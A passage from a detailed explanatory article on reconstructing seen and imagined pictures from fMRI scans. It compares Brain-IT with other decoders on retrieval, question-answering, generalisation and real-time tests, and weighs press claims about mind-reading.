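The benefit depended on matching each photograph with its own predicted response. The decoder did worse when the researchers shuffled the predictions among the photographs or replaced them with random noise. Too many predicted scans also hurt performance. The linear decoder usually stopped improving at four to eight predicted scans for each real one, and a deeper network at about four or fewer. This is probably because TRIBE v2's predictions lack the peculiarities of the individual brain, which matter more as the predictions outnumber the real scans.

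Benchetrit and colleagues tested image reconstruction only with all the real training photographs, using a system called DynaDiff. One predicted scan for each real one gave the best results, averaged over four NSD subjects:

| Metric | Real scans only | With an equal number of predicted scans |
|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.055 | 0.145 |
| Alex(2) | 86.2% | 90.9% |
| Alex(5) | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Eff (lower is better) | 0.758 | 0.701 |
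| SwAV (lower is better) | 0.419 | 0.375 |

All five metrics improved for every subject. The results support Beliy and colleagues' use of predicted scans in general, but they don't show how much such scans improve reconstructions after a single hour. They also show the limits of predicting scans for an average brain. The linear decoder performed at chance on NSD when trained only on TRIBE v2's predictions, although the deeper network did somewhat better.

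### Reconstruction without any scans for training

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pictorial Cortex*, tried to decode a new person's scans without any training on that person. Their system receives only the scan it has to decode. The team, which also built NeuroPictor, combined NSD, BOLD5000 and two other datasets, giving 219 people and about 817,000 pairs of scans and pictures, all projected onto a standard map of the cortex. Most of these people watched film clips rather than photographs.

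An autoencoder, pretrained on UK Biobank scans like NeuroPictor's encoder, first compresses each map into a latent $z$. One network, $F$, then splits the latent into a code $c$ for the picture and a code $n$ for whatever was peculiar to that trial. A second network, $C$, puts the latent back together:

$$(c, n) = F(z \mid e_{\text{person}}, e_{\text{data}}), \qquad \tilde z = C(c, n \mid e_{\text{person}}, e_{\text{data}})$$

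The learned vectors $e_{\text{person}}$ and $e_{\text{data}}$ describe the person and the dataset. During training, the researchers take two scans of the same picture, often from different people, and swap their picture codes. The second network must still rebuild both original latents. It can do this only if the picture code contains what the two scans have in common and the other inputs contain the personal differences.

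For a new person, the system begins with a neutral person vector. It then generates versions of the latent as if the scan had come from each of the known people in the same dataset, extracts a picture code from each version, and averages the codes:

$$c' = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} c^{(s)}$$

$S$ is the set of known people, plus the neutral vector. The average guides a diffusion model.

With NSD's subject 1 as the new person, the system scored 0.158 on PixCorr and 77.5% on CLIP. Its average scores over new people from all four datasets were 0.104 and 71.2%. Huo and colleagues also retrained MindEye2 for this task, replacing its personal input layers with the common map of the cortex. The retrained version reached only 56.5% on CLIP, not far above chance, so MindEye2 relies heavily on having some scans of a new person to adapt to them.

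Training on more people improved the results, most steeply between 10 and 25 people, but the results levelled off beyond about 150, so adding still more people from similar datasets would probably not replace even a short scan of the new person. The version of Brain-IT that used the least data from subject 1 has a CLIP score of 91.3% and more than twice the other system's PixCorr, although the two systems also differ in many other ways.

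### An hour on a 3-tesla scanner

All of Brain-IT's one-hour results come from NSD's 7-tesla scanner. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on those scans could adapt to someone in a 3-tesla scanner, which is far more common. They pretrained a reduced version of MindEye2 on seven NSD subjects and adapted it with one session of about an hour from a single participant, who was one of the paper's authors. They trained on 543 of the session's 693 trials, which had the same four-second timing as NSD. They then tested the model on 50 photographs from a second session, each shown three times.

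The table compares their results with other scores for a new person. The reduced MindEye2 scores use averages over the three showings of each test photograph.

| System | Training scans from the new person | Person tested | PixCorr | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-IT | 1 hour at 7 tesla | NSD subject 1 | 0.396 | 94.7% |
| Reduced MindEye2 | 1 hour at 7 tesla | NSD subject 1 | 0.231 | 78.8% |
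| The Pictorial Cortex | None | NSD subject 1 | 0.158 | 77.5% |
| Reduced MindEye2 | 1 hour at 3 tesla | Princeton participant | 0.160 | 75.4% |

MindEye2 reproduces layout especially poorly when it is adapted to the 3-tesla scanner, but Iyer and colleagues caution that the difference may come partly from the participants rather than the scanners. The reduced system also lacks MindEye2's blurry picture and refinement step, and 50 photographs are a small test set. The study does show that pretraining on 7-tesla scans can be useful on another scanner.

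The main aim was speed. Ordinary analysis uses the whole session to estimate the response to each picture, and the full processing can take a day. A real-time system can use only the data recorded so far, and it has to wait for the slow blood response. Iyer and colleagues ran a live session, then compared different waiting times by replaying the recorded scans as if they were arriving live. These scores use only the first showing of each test photograph:

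| Analysis | Time from picture to reconstruction | PixCorr | CLIP | Right photograph found among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About a day | 0.101 | 72.1% | 76% |
| At the end of each five-minute run | 2.7 minutes on average | 0.052 | 65.0% | 66% |
| Slow real-time | 36 seconds | 0.062 | 63.7% | 58% |
| Fast real-time | About 15 seconds | 0.088 | 62.9% | 36% |

In the fast version, waiting for the blood response takes about eight seconds and generating the picture takes almost five. *Reading Minds (Almost)*, an article by d’Oleire Uquillas on Princeton's AI blog, describes the results as fuzzy but "unmistakably related to the original image". However, the PixCorr of 0.088 is above the 0.014 for randomly chosen photographs but indicates very little correct layout, and the CLIP score of 62.9% is closer to chance than to any of the one-hour scores on NSD. Iyer and colleagues themselves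 write that the reconstructions clearly lack fidelity. The fast version is much better at finding the right photograph, a task in which guessing would succeed only 2% of the time.

The usual practice of averaging test scans also improved the study's results. With ordinary analysis at 3 tesla, the system found the right photograph 90% of the time when it averaged scans from three showings and 76% of the time when it used only one. An hour of training scans therefore doesn't guarantee the published quality for a picture that a person sees only once.

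Iyer and colleagues mention Brain-IT's better results with limited data and suggest that newer systems could replace MindEye2 in their setup. Brain-IT's large lead with one hour of scans makes it a natural candidate, but it would first have to work with noisier 3-tesla scans and a faster, less accurate estimate of each voxel's response. Optimising the coarse picture separately for each scan could also add to the setup's delay.

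## The errors Brain-IT still makes

Beliy and colleagues write that Brain-IT's reconstructions still sometimes get the content or the fine details wrong. In an appendix, they show failures where the content is about right but the layout is wrong, or the reverse. They don't report how often either kind of failure occurs.

Brain-IT can get a picture's content right and its layout wrong, or vice versa, because it uses one BIT to predict the content and another to predict the coarse picture. A picture with the right content in the wrong places would typically have a high CLIP score and a low PixCorr, and a picture with the opposite fault would have the reverse. The published scores are averages over 1,000 photographs, so they can't show whether errors in layout and content occur in the same pictures.

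Researchers have described similar failures of other systems in more detail. Ozcelik and VanRullen show Brain-Diffuser adding a sea that wasn't in the photograph and turning a monkey into a child. Huo and colleagues report that NeuroPictor sometimes generated polar bears without the water in the original scene. *Wills Aligner* (2024), a paper on another system that learns from several people, shows the system failing to reconstruct broccoli from subject 4's scans. It also reports that reconstructions often contain objects that weren't in the photograph, which it attributes to the image generator's prior knowledge.

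### Finding the right photograph among 1,000

Many of the standard scores are close to their maximum, but Beliy and colleagues caution that this is misleading because it comes largely from two-way comparisons. They therefore also ran a harder test, 1,000-way retrieval, on subject 1's reconstructions. This test uses CLIP embeddings to compare each reconstruction with 1,000 original photographs, and a reconstruction succeeds only if it is more similar to its own photograph than to any of the other 999. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

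| System | 1,000-way retrieval, subject 1 | Two-way CLIP score, four subjects | Average number of closer rivals in the two-way test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-IT | 39.3% | 96.4% | 36 |
| NeuroPictor | 25.5% | 93.3% | 67 |
| MindEye2 | 23.8% | 93.0% | 70 |
| MindTuner | 23.1% | 93.8% | 62 |

Brain-IT is well ahead of the older systems, but it still fails the 1,000-way test for about six photographs in ten. It fails if even one of the 999 other images is closer than the right one. Its two-way score of 96.4% means that it loses 3.6% of comparisons, so on average about 36 of those 999 images are closer.

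The errors must also be concentrated in some of the photographs. If Brain-IT had an independent 96.4% chance of winning each comparison, it would win all 999 with a probability of $0.964^{999}$, or about $10^{-16}$. In an invented example, ten photographs have 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 25, 25 and 295 closer rivals. The average is 36, which gives a two-way score of 96.4%, yet four of the ten have no closer rival and pass the harder test. The real distribution is probably similarly uneven, with many near misses and some complete failures.

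A high two-way score doesn't even require much information about the individual picture. Imagine that the test set consists of 50 types of scene, such as baseball games, with 20 photographs of each. A system that always recognises the type but nothing else would have to guess among 20 photographs. It would pick the right one 5% of the time. On average, 9.5 of the other 19 would rank above it, so the two-way score would be

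$$1 - \frac{9.5}{999} \approx 99\%$$

Retrieval is therefore a better test of whether a reconstruction contains anything specific to the picture. But a good reconstruction of a baseball game can still fail if another photograph of a baseball game is slightly closer to it. Retrieval also depends on CLIP, so a success doesn't guarantee that the layout is right.

The two scores are only roughly comparable, because the retrieval scores come from subject 1, who has the cleanest scans, while the 96.4% is an average over four subjects. With one hour of training data, Brain-IT makes about a quarter fewer CLIP errors for subject 1 than it does on average across the four subjects. If the same is true with 40 hours, about 27 wrong images are closer to a reconstruction for subject 1 than the right image is, rather than 36.

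The two tests may also use different versions of CLIP. The usual two-way score uses CLIP ViT-L/14, but Beliy and colleagues don't name the version they used for retrieval. If it was the larger OpenCLIP network whose tokens Brain-IT predicts, the retrieval test could favour Brain-IT over NeuroPictor, but not obviously over MindEye2 and MindTuner, which predict the same tokens.

Brain-IT's average result on the retrieval test doesn't fit Live Science's description of it as recreating pictures with "eerie accuracy", though that description may be fair for the best examples.

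### Which questions a scan can answer

Retrieval measures how often a reconstruction is specific enough, but not which details are missing. A later study from the same group, *Brain-IT-VQA* (Beliy, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for identifying those details. It adapted BIT for visual question answering (VQA), so that it could answer written questions about the picture a person saw.

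The system doesn't generate a picture. BIT predicts two sets of vectors from the scan:

1. One set imitates the image features that InstructBLIP, a program for answering questions about images, normally computes from a photograph. A component of InstructBLIP called the Q-Former then extracts what is relevant to the question.
2. The other set imitates the Q-Former's output, so it can go to the language model directly.

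The system averages the results of the two paths and passes the average to the language model with the question. The researchers first trained BIT to match the vectors that InstructBLIP computes from the real photographs, then fine-tuned BIT and the Q-Former on questions and answers. They left the language model unchanged.

The team also created NSD-VQA, a set of about 20 questions for each NSD photograph. A vision-language model described the objects and scene in each photograph, and the researchers used templates to turn the descriptions into questions. For counts, they kept only answers on which two models agreed. Most of the other reference answers depend on one model's description, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers.

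The table shows accuracy on the shared test photographs, averaged over subjects 1, 2, 5 and 7. For comparison, Beliy and colleagues gave the model the questions without any scan. The last column is the share of errors that adding the scan removes, $(a - g)/(1 - g)$, where $a$ is the accuracy with the scan and $g$ is the accuracy without it.

| Question about | With scan | Without scan | Errors removed |
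|---|---|---|---|
| Person (yes or no) | 93.3% | 47.8% | 87% |
| Scene (indoors or outdoors) | 93.0% | 50.0% | 86% |
| Animal (yes or no) | 89.6% | 52.6% | 78% |
| Animal (which kind) | 62.3% | 7.7% | 59% |
| Location (which kind of place) | 60.2% | 2.5% | 59% |
| Vehicle (which kind) | 70.7% | 28.9% | 59% |
| Number of objects | 71.6% | 41.9% | 51% |
| Food (which kind) | 54.0% | 21.0% | 42% |
| Colour | 47.8% | 41.8% | 10% |

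The system is good at broad distinctions, such as whether a scene is indoors. It is much less reliable at identifying the exact kind of animal or food, which is consistent with errors in the reconstructed images, such as a child in place of a monkey. The researchers point out that open questions are also harder simply because they have more possible answers. A low score on these questions therefore doesn't always mean that the information is missing from the scan.

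Colour is the clearest failure. The scan raises accuracy on colour questions by only six points, so most of the correct answers could come from knowing which colours are common. An earlier system, MindLLM, does no better, scoring 47.8% for subject 1 compared with 48.2% for Brain-IT-VQA.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Brain-IT's large lead on colour SSIM, because the two results measure different things. A reconstruction can have roughly the right colours in the right areas even if nobody can tell from it what colour a particular object was. Brain-IT-VQA also lacks Brain-IT's low-level branch and relies on features suited to answering questions in words, so the scan could contain colour information that doesn't reach the language model.

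Questions about position are another weak point. They cover whether an object is in the foreground or the background, and the system answers 73.6% of them correctly, compared with 33.0% without a scan. But if those are the only two possible answers, reversing every answer the model gives without a scan would yield 67.0%, so the scan adds less than seven points by that standard. None of the questions covers whether an object is on the left or the right, so they reveal little about the layout errors in Brain-IT's pictures.

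The same caution applies to the other low scores without a scan. A model that always gave the most common answer might score above 2.5% on location, so the last column probably overstates how much the scan helps with some open questions. The table omits actions and poses because the paper's averages for them don't match its scores for the individual subjects.

Brain-IT-VQA also misses some of the information in a scan. For subject 1, MindLLM is better at questions about position (77.5% against 73.9%) and counting (73.9% against 71.4%), although it is far worse at naming foods and locations.

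### Where the errors can enter

A wrong detail in a reconstruction can come from the scan, BIT's predictions, the coarse picture or the image generator. The published tests measure some of these effects on average but don't trace the cause of any particular failure.

Beliy and colleagues suggest that the failures may partly reflect the limits of fMRI, but they didn't test this, for example by adding noise to the scans. According to the Brain-IT-VQA paper, this kind of decoding assumes that earlier pictures don't influence the response to the current one, and that the brain responds the same way each time a picture appears. The second assumption justifies averaging the responses to several showings. If the response drifts over time, the average blends different responses instead of just removing noise.

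Noise in one brain region could also spoil some of a reconstruction's content without disturbing its layout. In the Brain-IT-VQA study, the researchers hid random sets of the 128 voxel clusters in 10,000 trials and measured how the accuracy changed. For subject 1, accuracy on questions about what a person was holding depended mostly on a few regions, while accuracy on questions about food depended on a wider area of the ventral visual cortex. The researchers describe this analysis as a demonstration rather than a definitive map.

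Noise in the scans probably doesn't explain all of the errors. MindEye2 finds the right photograph among 300 candidates 98.8% of the time when it uses embeddings trained for matching, but only 23.8% of the time when the search uses its finished pictures and has 1,000 candidates. The second search is harder and uses different embeddings, but such a large gap suggests that much of the information in a scan is missing from the finished picture.

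Another experiment with Brain-IT points in the same direction. Beliy and colleagues used VQA-v2, a set of questions about COCO photographs with answers written by people, and compared three ways of answering them for subject 1:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy on VQA-v2 |
|---|---|
| Original photographs, with InstructBLIP | 72.3% |
| Scans, with Brain-IT-VQA | 57.0% |
| Brain-IT's reconstructions, with InstructBLIP | 52.8% |

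InstructBLIP scores 19.5 points lower when it answers questions about the reconstructions than about the original images. Brain-IT-VQA, which answers directly from the scan, recovers 4.2 of those points, so at least some of the loss seems to occur when Brain-IT turns the scan into a picture. Part of that 4.2-point gain may come from fine-tuning, because the researchers trained Brain-IT-VQA to answer questions from scans but don't mention fine-tuning InstructBLIP for the reconstructions.

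When BIT predicts the wrong tokens, the generator receives a wrong description of the image. This effect is hard to measure on its own. MindEye2's generator reached a PixCorr of 0.676 when given the true tokens of COCO images, while Brain-IT's semantic branch reaches 0.336 with tokens predicted from scans. The test images differ, and Brain-IT's joint training changed the generator, but the gap is large enough to suggest that inaccurate predictions account for much of the lost layout. The comparison doesn't show whether the scan lacks the information or BIT fails to extract it.

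Beliy and colleagues suggest that richer image features might help where Brain-IT fails. Such features would help only if the scan contains the needed information and the current features leave it out.

In the branch test, starting from the coarse picture improves most scores on average, but it may not help with every photograph. Since an accurate outline can correct the content, a wrong one can presumably introduce errors, for instance by making the generator more likely to produce a horse than a giraffe. The generator then has limited room to correct a bad arrangement. Comparing each photograph's scores with and without the coarse picture would show how often it does harm, but the preprint gives only averages.

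The generator fills in details that the predicted tokens don't specify. The refinement step then smooths textures and corrects facial details, according to Beliy and colleagues, whose example shows a cat with more natural-looking eyes afterwards. They don't report Brain-IT's scores without this step. In MindEye2, a similar step made the pictures more natural but slightly lowered two of the content scores, so the same trade-off is possible in Brain-IT.

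### Why sharp detail isn't evidence

The cat's eyes show how detail can look convincing without coming from the scan. The refinement model was trained on ordinary images, and it makes the eyes look the way cats' eyes usually look. If they also resemble the eyes of the cat in the photograph, that may be because most cats' eyes are similar.

The general argument is a matter of probability. Let $R$ mean that the system read a detail from the scan, and $S$ that the detail looks sharp. Seeing a sharp detail changes the odds of $R$ as follows:

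$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\text{not } R \mid S)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \text{not } R)}$$

A diffusion model produces sharp details whether or not the scan specifies them, so sharpness is hardly any evidence that a detail came from the scan. If a quarter of the details in a picture came from the scan, a sharp detail would have about a one-in-four chance of being one of them. A blurred outline in Brain-IT's coarse picture can be more informative, since the blur may show that the outline's position was uncertain.

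If a detail matches the original photograph, that is better evidence that it came from the scan than its sharpness is, provided the detail is unusual enough that the generator wouldn't have added it anyway. A green field in a baseball picture proves little, because a generator will usually draw one. An umbrella in the right corner of the field would be much harder to explain without information from the scan.

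When the original image isn't available, running the generator several times on the same scan with different random noise can reveal some invented details. If a dog's collar is red in one picture, blue in the next and missing from a third, the scan evidently didn't determine it. A collar that is red every time could still result from the generator's tendencies, so consistency doesn't prove that a detail is real. The Brain-IT preprint doesn't include such a test.

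## Tests with unfamiliar and imagined images

NSD's test photographs are new to the systems, but they come from the same collection as the training photographs. A high score could mean that a system decoded the particular picture from the scan, or that it identified a familiar kind of scene and generated a typical example.

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Ken Shirakawa, Yukiyasu Kamitani and colleagues argue that recent realistic reconstructions depend heavily on the second process, which they call a combination of classification and hallucination. They reran the original Osaka system, Brain-Diffuser, and iCNN, a 2019 method that Kamitani helped develop. iCNN uses linear regression to predict features of VGG-19, a deeper version of the VGG-16 network in Brain-IT, and then searches for an image with those features.

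### How similar the training and test photographs are

Shirakawa and colleagues computed CLIP embeddings of the captions of NSD's photographs and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps similar items close together. The plot showed about 40 clusters, a rough count made by eye. A single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe each cluster. The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs.

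They also searched the training set for the photographs most similar to each test photograph. In the examples they show, the matches resemble the test photograph in layout as well as content. Even a correct layout could therefore come partly from training on similar scenes.

As in the earlier example with 50 types of scene, a system can get a high two-way score by recognising only the type. Shirakawa and colleagues derived a general formula for this. Suppose the test set has $k$ equally large categories. The system guesses when both pictures belong to the same category and is right with probability $q$ when they don't. With many test pictures, its score is

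$$\text{Two-way} = \frac{1}{k} \times 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) q$$

With two categories and $q = 1$, the score is already 75%. With 40 categories it is 98.75%, higher than Brain-IT's CLIP score.

Brain-IT's 39.3% in the 1,000-way retrieval test is harder to explain this way. A system that could tell 40 kinds of scene apart but had to guess within each kind would score only 4%. To reach 39.3%, it would have to distinguish about 390 kinds.

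Copying a similar training photograph can't explain Brain-IT's layout scores either, since the closest matches the NeuroPictor team found scored about 20 points lower on Alex(2). Brain-IT must extract more from an NSD scan than the type of scene. These scores don't show whether it could do so for an unfamiliar type of scene.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives from generative AI, also recommends hard identification tests. In its example with 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction passes about 90% of the time and a spurious one about 1%, so a pass multiplies the odds that the reconstruction is genuine by 90. The candidates must include similar scenes, because if only one of the 100 photographs shows tennis, a system can pass just by recognising tennis.

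### The same systems on Deeprecon

Kamitani's group had collected another dataset, Deeprecon, for its work on iCNN. Deeprecon's natural test photographs belong to categories missing from the training set. It also has artificial test images, including simple shapes. The Osaka system and Brain-Diffuser need captions for training, but the photographs had none, so Shirakawa and colleagues had crowd workers write five for each training photograph.

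On NSD, Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the layout and content, and the Osaka system captured the content. On Deeprecon, both still produced realistic images, but they resembled the originals much less. Both systems turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic pictures. iCNN's images looked less natural but preserved the main structures on both datasets.

This comparison relies on example pictures rather than scores. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 brain responses per person, compared with up to 30,000 in NSD, so part of the decline may come from less training data. iCNN had the advantage of being developed on Deeprecon, although it also worked on NSD.

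In another experiment, Shirakawa and colleagues tested how convincing the Osaka system's images could be without real information from the brain. They shuffled each voxel's responses among the test photographs, which destroyed the link between scan and photograph. They then generated five images per shuffled scan and kept the one most similar to the original photograph, and some of the images they kept looked convincing.

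Takagi and Nishimoto used the same best-of-five selection for the example images in their first paper. In their follow-up report, they showed three of the five images, chosen at random. The criticism applies to the examples in the first paper but not to their identification scores, which they averaged over all five images.

The researchers also gave each system the true features of a photograph instead of features predicted from a scan. The Osaka system and Brain-Diffuser produced pictures with similar content but a different appearance, while iCNN came close to the original. Better decoding alone would therefore not have made the two diffusion-based systems reproduce the photograph accurately. This limitation applies less to Brain-IT because its generator, taken from MindEye2, was built to reproduce a picture from its true embedding.

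### Leaving out a kind of scene

To test unfamiliar content within NSD, Shirakawa and colleagues divided the photographs into 40 clusters and removed one cluster at a time from the training data. They trained a regression on the rest, predicted CLIP features for test photographs that belonged to the removed cluster, and checked which cluster's average was closest to each prediction. A control used the same number of training photographs but included that cluster.

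Guessing would give the correct cluster 2.5% of the time. When the correct cluster was missing from training, accuracy was often 0%, because the predictions moved towards clusters in the training data. Accuracy was much higher in the control version, so a smaller training set doesn't explain the failure.

Yet two-way identification often stayed above the 50% expected by chance. For example, a prediction for a skiing photograph might most closely match surfing photographs and still be closer to the skiing photograph than to one of a kitchen. A two-way score above chance is therefore weak evidence that a system can decode new kinds of content.

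In a harder test, with all the clusters included in the training data, each prediction had to be closer to the features of its own test photograph than to those of any of the 8,859 training photographs. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP predictions almost never succeeded. iCNN's predictions of intermediate VGG-19 features did moderately well, so the scans contained information about individual pictures that the CLIP regression had missed.

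### Why predictions stay near the training photographs

The form of ridge regression explains much of the failure. Let $X$ contain the training scans and $Y$ the features of the matching photographs, with one row per example. For a new scan $x$, the prediction is

$$\hat y = Y^\top m = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i, \qquad m = X\left(X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} x$$

The scan determines the weights $m_i$, but the prediction is always a weighted sum of the training photographs' features $y_i$. Suppose all tennis photographs have the features (1, 0, 0), all giraffe photographs (0, 1, 0) and all skiing photographs (0, 0, 1). A regression trained only on tennis and giraffes will predict 0 for the third number whatever the scan contains, so it can never predict skiing. Real clusters aren't this uniform, but the same restriction applies to any feature that hardly varies in the training set.

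Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". They expect non-linear networks to show it too, perhaps more strongly, because flexible models can fit their training data more closely.

Researchers tested the explanation in a simulation. They generated clustered features, turned them into artificial brain responses with added noise, and trained a ridge regression on 500,000 examples. They then tested how well it identified examples from a cluster missing from training. With few training clusters, accuracy was 0%, even though the model identified familiar clusters perfectly. With enough clusters, it did as well on the new cluster as on familiar ones.

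The number of examples was the same each time, so the difference came from their variety. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. This is encouraging, because a dataset would need to cover the main ways in which pictures differ rather than every combination of them. However, the simulation can't show how many kinds of picture would be enough for people, because real brain responses are more complicated than simulated ones.

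### Imagining pictures in the scanner

Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025), in *NSD-Imagery*, tested whether systems trained on seen pictures also work on imagined ones. All eight NSD subjects returned for another 7-tesla session. Beforehand, they memorised 18 letters, each of which stood for something to imagine:

- six simple shapes, consisting of four bars at different angles and two crosses
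- six complex scenes, consisting of five NSD test photographs and an artwork
- six words, such as "stripes", "banana" and "mammal"

In an imagery trial, a letter appeared inside an empty frame for three seconds. The subject imagined the matching picture within the frame and then reported whether the mental image had been vivid. In other trials, the subject saw the pictures. Each subject saw every shape and scene eight times and imagined it 16 times.

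Kneeland and colleagues tested five systems trained on ordinary NSD scans: MindEye, MindEye2, Brain-Diffuser, iCNN and the Osaka system with decoded captions. They recruited 500 people online to compare an original picture with two reconstructions, one from the matching scan and one from the scan for another picture of the same type. The table shows how often they picked the reconstruction from the matching scan. Guessing would give 50%.

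| System | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |
| MindEye | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Osaka system with captions | 49.0% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 48.3% |

Good scores on seen images didn't predict good scores on imagined ones. MindEye2 was the best system for seen scenes, but its score fell by almost 26 points when people imagined them, while Brain-Diffuser's fell by less than 6. The Osaka system performed at chance even on seen images, so little can be learned about imagination from its results.

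Raters' similarity scores for reconstructions of the same picture when seen and when imagined were only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.22, depending on the system).

Layout accuracy fell especially far. MindEye2 has a PixCorr of 0.322 on NSD's usual test photographs, but in the new session its score was 0.161 for seen shapes and scenes and 0.036 for imagined ones. iCNN had the highest PixCorr for imagined pictures, at only 0.108. Kneeland and colleagues point out that imagining a picture produces a weaker signal than seeing one, with lower spatial resolution in the early visual cortex.

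The researchers suspect that MindEye2's large OpenCLIP embeddings are too hard to predict from such a weak signal. Brain-Diffuser may perform better because it uses simple ridge regression and predicts both image and text features. They didn't change these components one at a time, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Researchers also can't be sure what a subject pictured. Someone asked to imagine a photograph may remember it wrongly, but researchers can only compare the reconstruction with the photograph itself. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of research on decoding imagined pictures, calls the difference between the mental image and the photograph a "proxy gap" and treats it as a systematic bias. In every reviewed study that scored reconstructions against an image, people recalled a picture they had seen before rather than inventing one.

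### Replies and later tests

Kneeland and colleagues consider their results a partial answer to the Kyoto criticism. Bars and crosses are very different from NSD's photographs, yet the reconstructions often kept the shapes' orientation. A system that could only recognise familiar scenes shouldn't be able to do this. But the systems also filled the shapes with meaningless natural detail, and the researchers accept that the training photographs limit what the systems can produce.

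In 2024, Kneeland, St-Yves and colleagues titled a conference abstract *fMRI vision reconstruction methods robustly generalize to mental imagery*. In their 2025 paper, they limit that claim to several systems and stress how badly MindEye2 did.

The Kyoto researchers still see value in the pictures diffusion-based systems produce, which can illustrate what kind of content a system has decoded, provided nobody mistakes them for faithful reconstructions. They recommend dividing NSD's photographs differently, so that test photographs don't closely resemble those used in training.

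More recent work has begun to test systems on images other than NSD's usual photographs. *MIRAGE* presents a system designed to learn from seen pictures and decode imagined ones. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) tests an NSD-trained system directly on NSD-Imagery and also uses Deeprecon.

Kay, Cichy and colleagues (2026), who include some of NSD's creators, acknowledge in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* that datasets like NSD don't allow strict tests on unfamiliar kinds of image, because their pictures are all natural scenes. NSD-Synthetic extends NSD with scans of people viewing artificial images, which makes such tests possible.

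### What to expect from Brain-IT

Beliy and colleagues report no tests on Deeprecon or on imagined images in the Brain-IT preprint. The NSD-Synthetic test mentioned in the conference paper's online summary uses artificial images, not imagined ones.

Kim and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to the Kyoto hold-out test. In their experiment, Brain-IT did much worse on objects missing from a subject's training photographs but didn't fail completely. The result isn't directly comparable with the 0% in the Kyoto test, which used narrower categories and a different measure.

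Brain-IT's design suggests that its low-level branch could help with unfamiliar pictures, though this is an inference, not a test result. Like iCNN, the branch predicts VGG features, which did better than CLIP features in the Kyoto tests. It predicts them separately for each position, so it might combine familiar edges and colours into a new arrangement.

Deep Image Prior should also help, because it doesn't learn from photographs what a scene should look like. Shirakawa and colleagues used it to recover pictures from true VGG-19 features, and it worked reasonably well up to the 13th of the network's 19 layers. Brain-IT's coarse picture of an artificial shape might therefore be more accurate than its finished one, since the diffusion model and the refinement step both favour natural scenes.

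The 120,000 extra COCO photographs could make Brain-IT more specialised in everyday scenes. In the Kyoto simulation, more examples didn't help unless they added variety. The extra photographs may still help with objects that a subject rarely saw in the scanner, as Kim and colleagues found, but they are unlikely to help Brain-IT reconstruct bars and crosses.

Imagined pictures could be harder still. Brain-IT's semantic branch starts from the same OpenCLIP embeddings as MindEye2, which did poorly on imagined pictures. Joint training may have made those embeddings easier to predict. But Brain-IT's biggest advantage is in layout, and imagined pictures seem to carry less information about layout, so the lead it has on NSD could shrink or disappear when it reconstructs them.

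### Claims about thoughts and dreams

The subjects were looking at the photographs while the scanner recorded their brains, but press reports have gone well beyond these results. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi titled its article *Israeli Scientists Develop 'Brain-IT' AI System to Reconstruct Images from Thoughts* (2026). בליזובסקי (2026) is more careful, explaining in *חוקרי ויצמן משחזרים תמונות מפעילות מוחית*, a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan, that the results don't prove an ability to read free thoughts, intentions or dreams.

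The Osaka system had attracted similar headlines. In Scientific American's *AI Can Re-create What You See from a Brain Scan*, Shailee Jain, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the work, said, "I don't think we're mind reading." Shirakawa and colleagues add that most systems analyse scans after the session, often average scans from several viewings of a picture, and probably need the person's cooperation.

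Beliy and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute list revealing the content of dreams among the possible uses of image reconstruction. In *«Sehr beeindruckend»: KI rekonstruiert Bilder direkt aus dem Gehirn*, Diemer (2026) presents making dreams visible as the developers' aim.

In a statement in 财联社's *AI“读心”新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, Irani calls decoding video, such as the images in a dream, especially difficult. Video changes dozens of times a second, while one fMRI scan takes about two seconds. Irani says that reading dreams may become possible in the distant future if researchers can overcome all the obstacles.

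Dreams are hard to reconstruct for another reason besides speed. As Zhang and colleagues point out in their review of imagined pictures, a dream has no cue or known picture to check a reconstruction against. Researchers could ask dreamers what they saw once they wake up, but dreamers might misremember.
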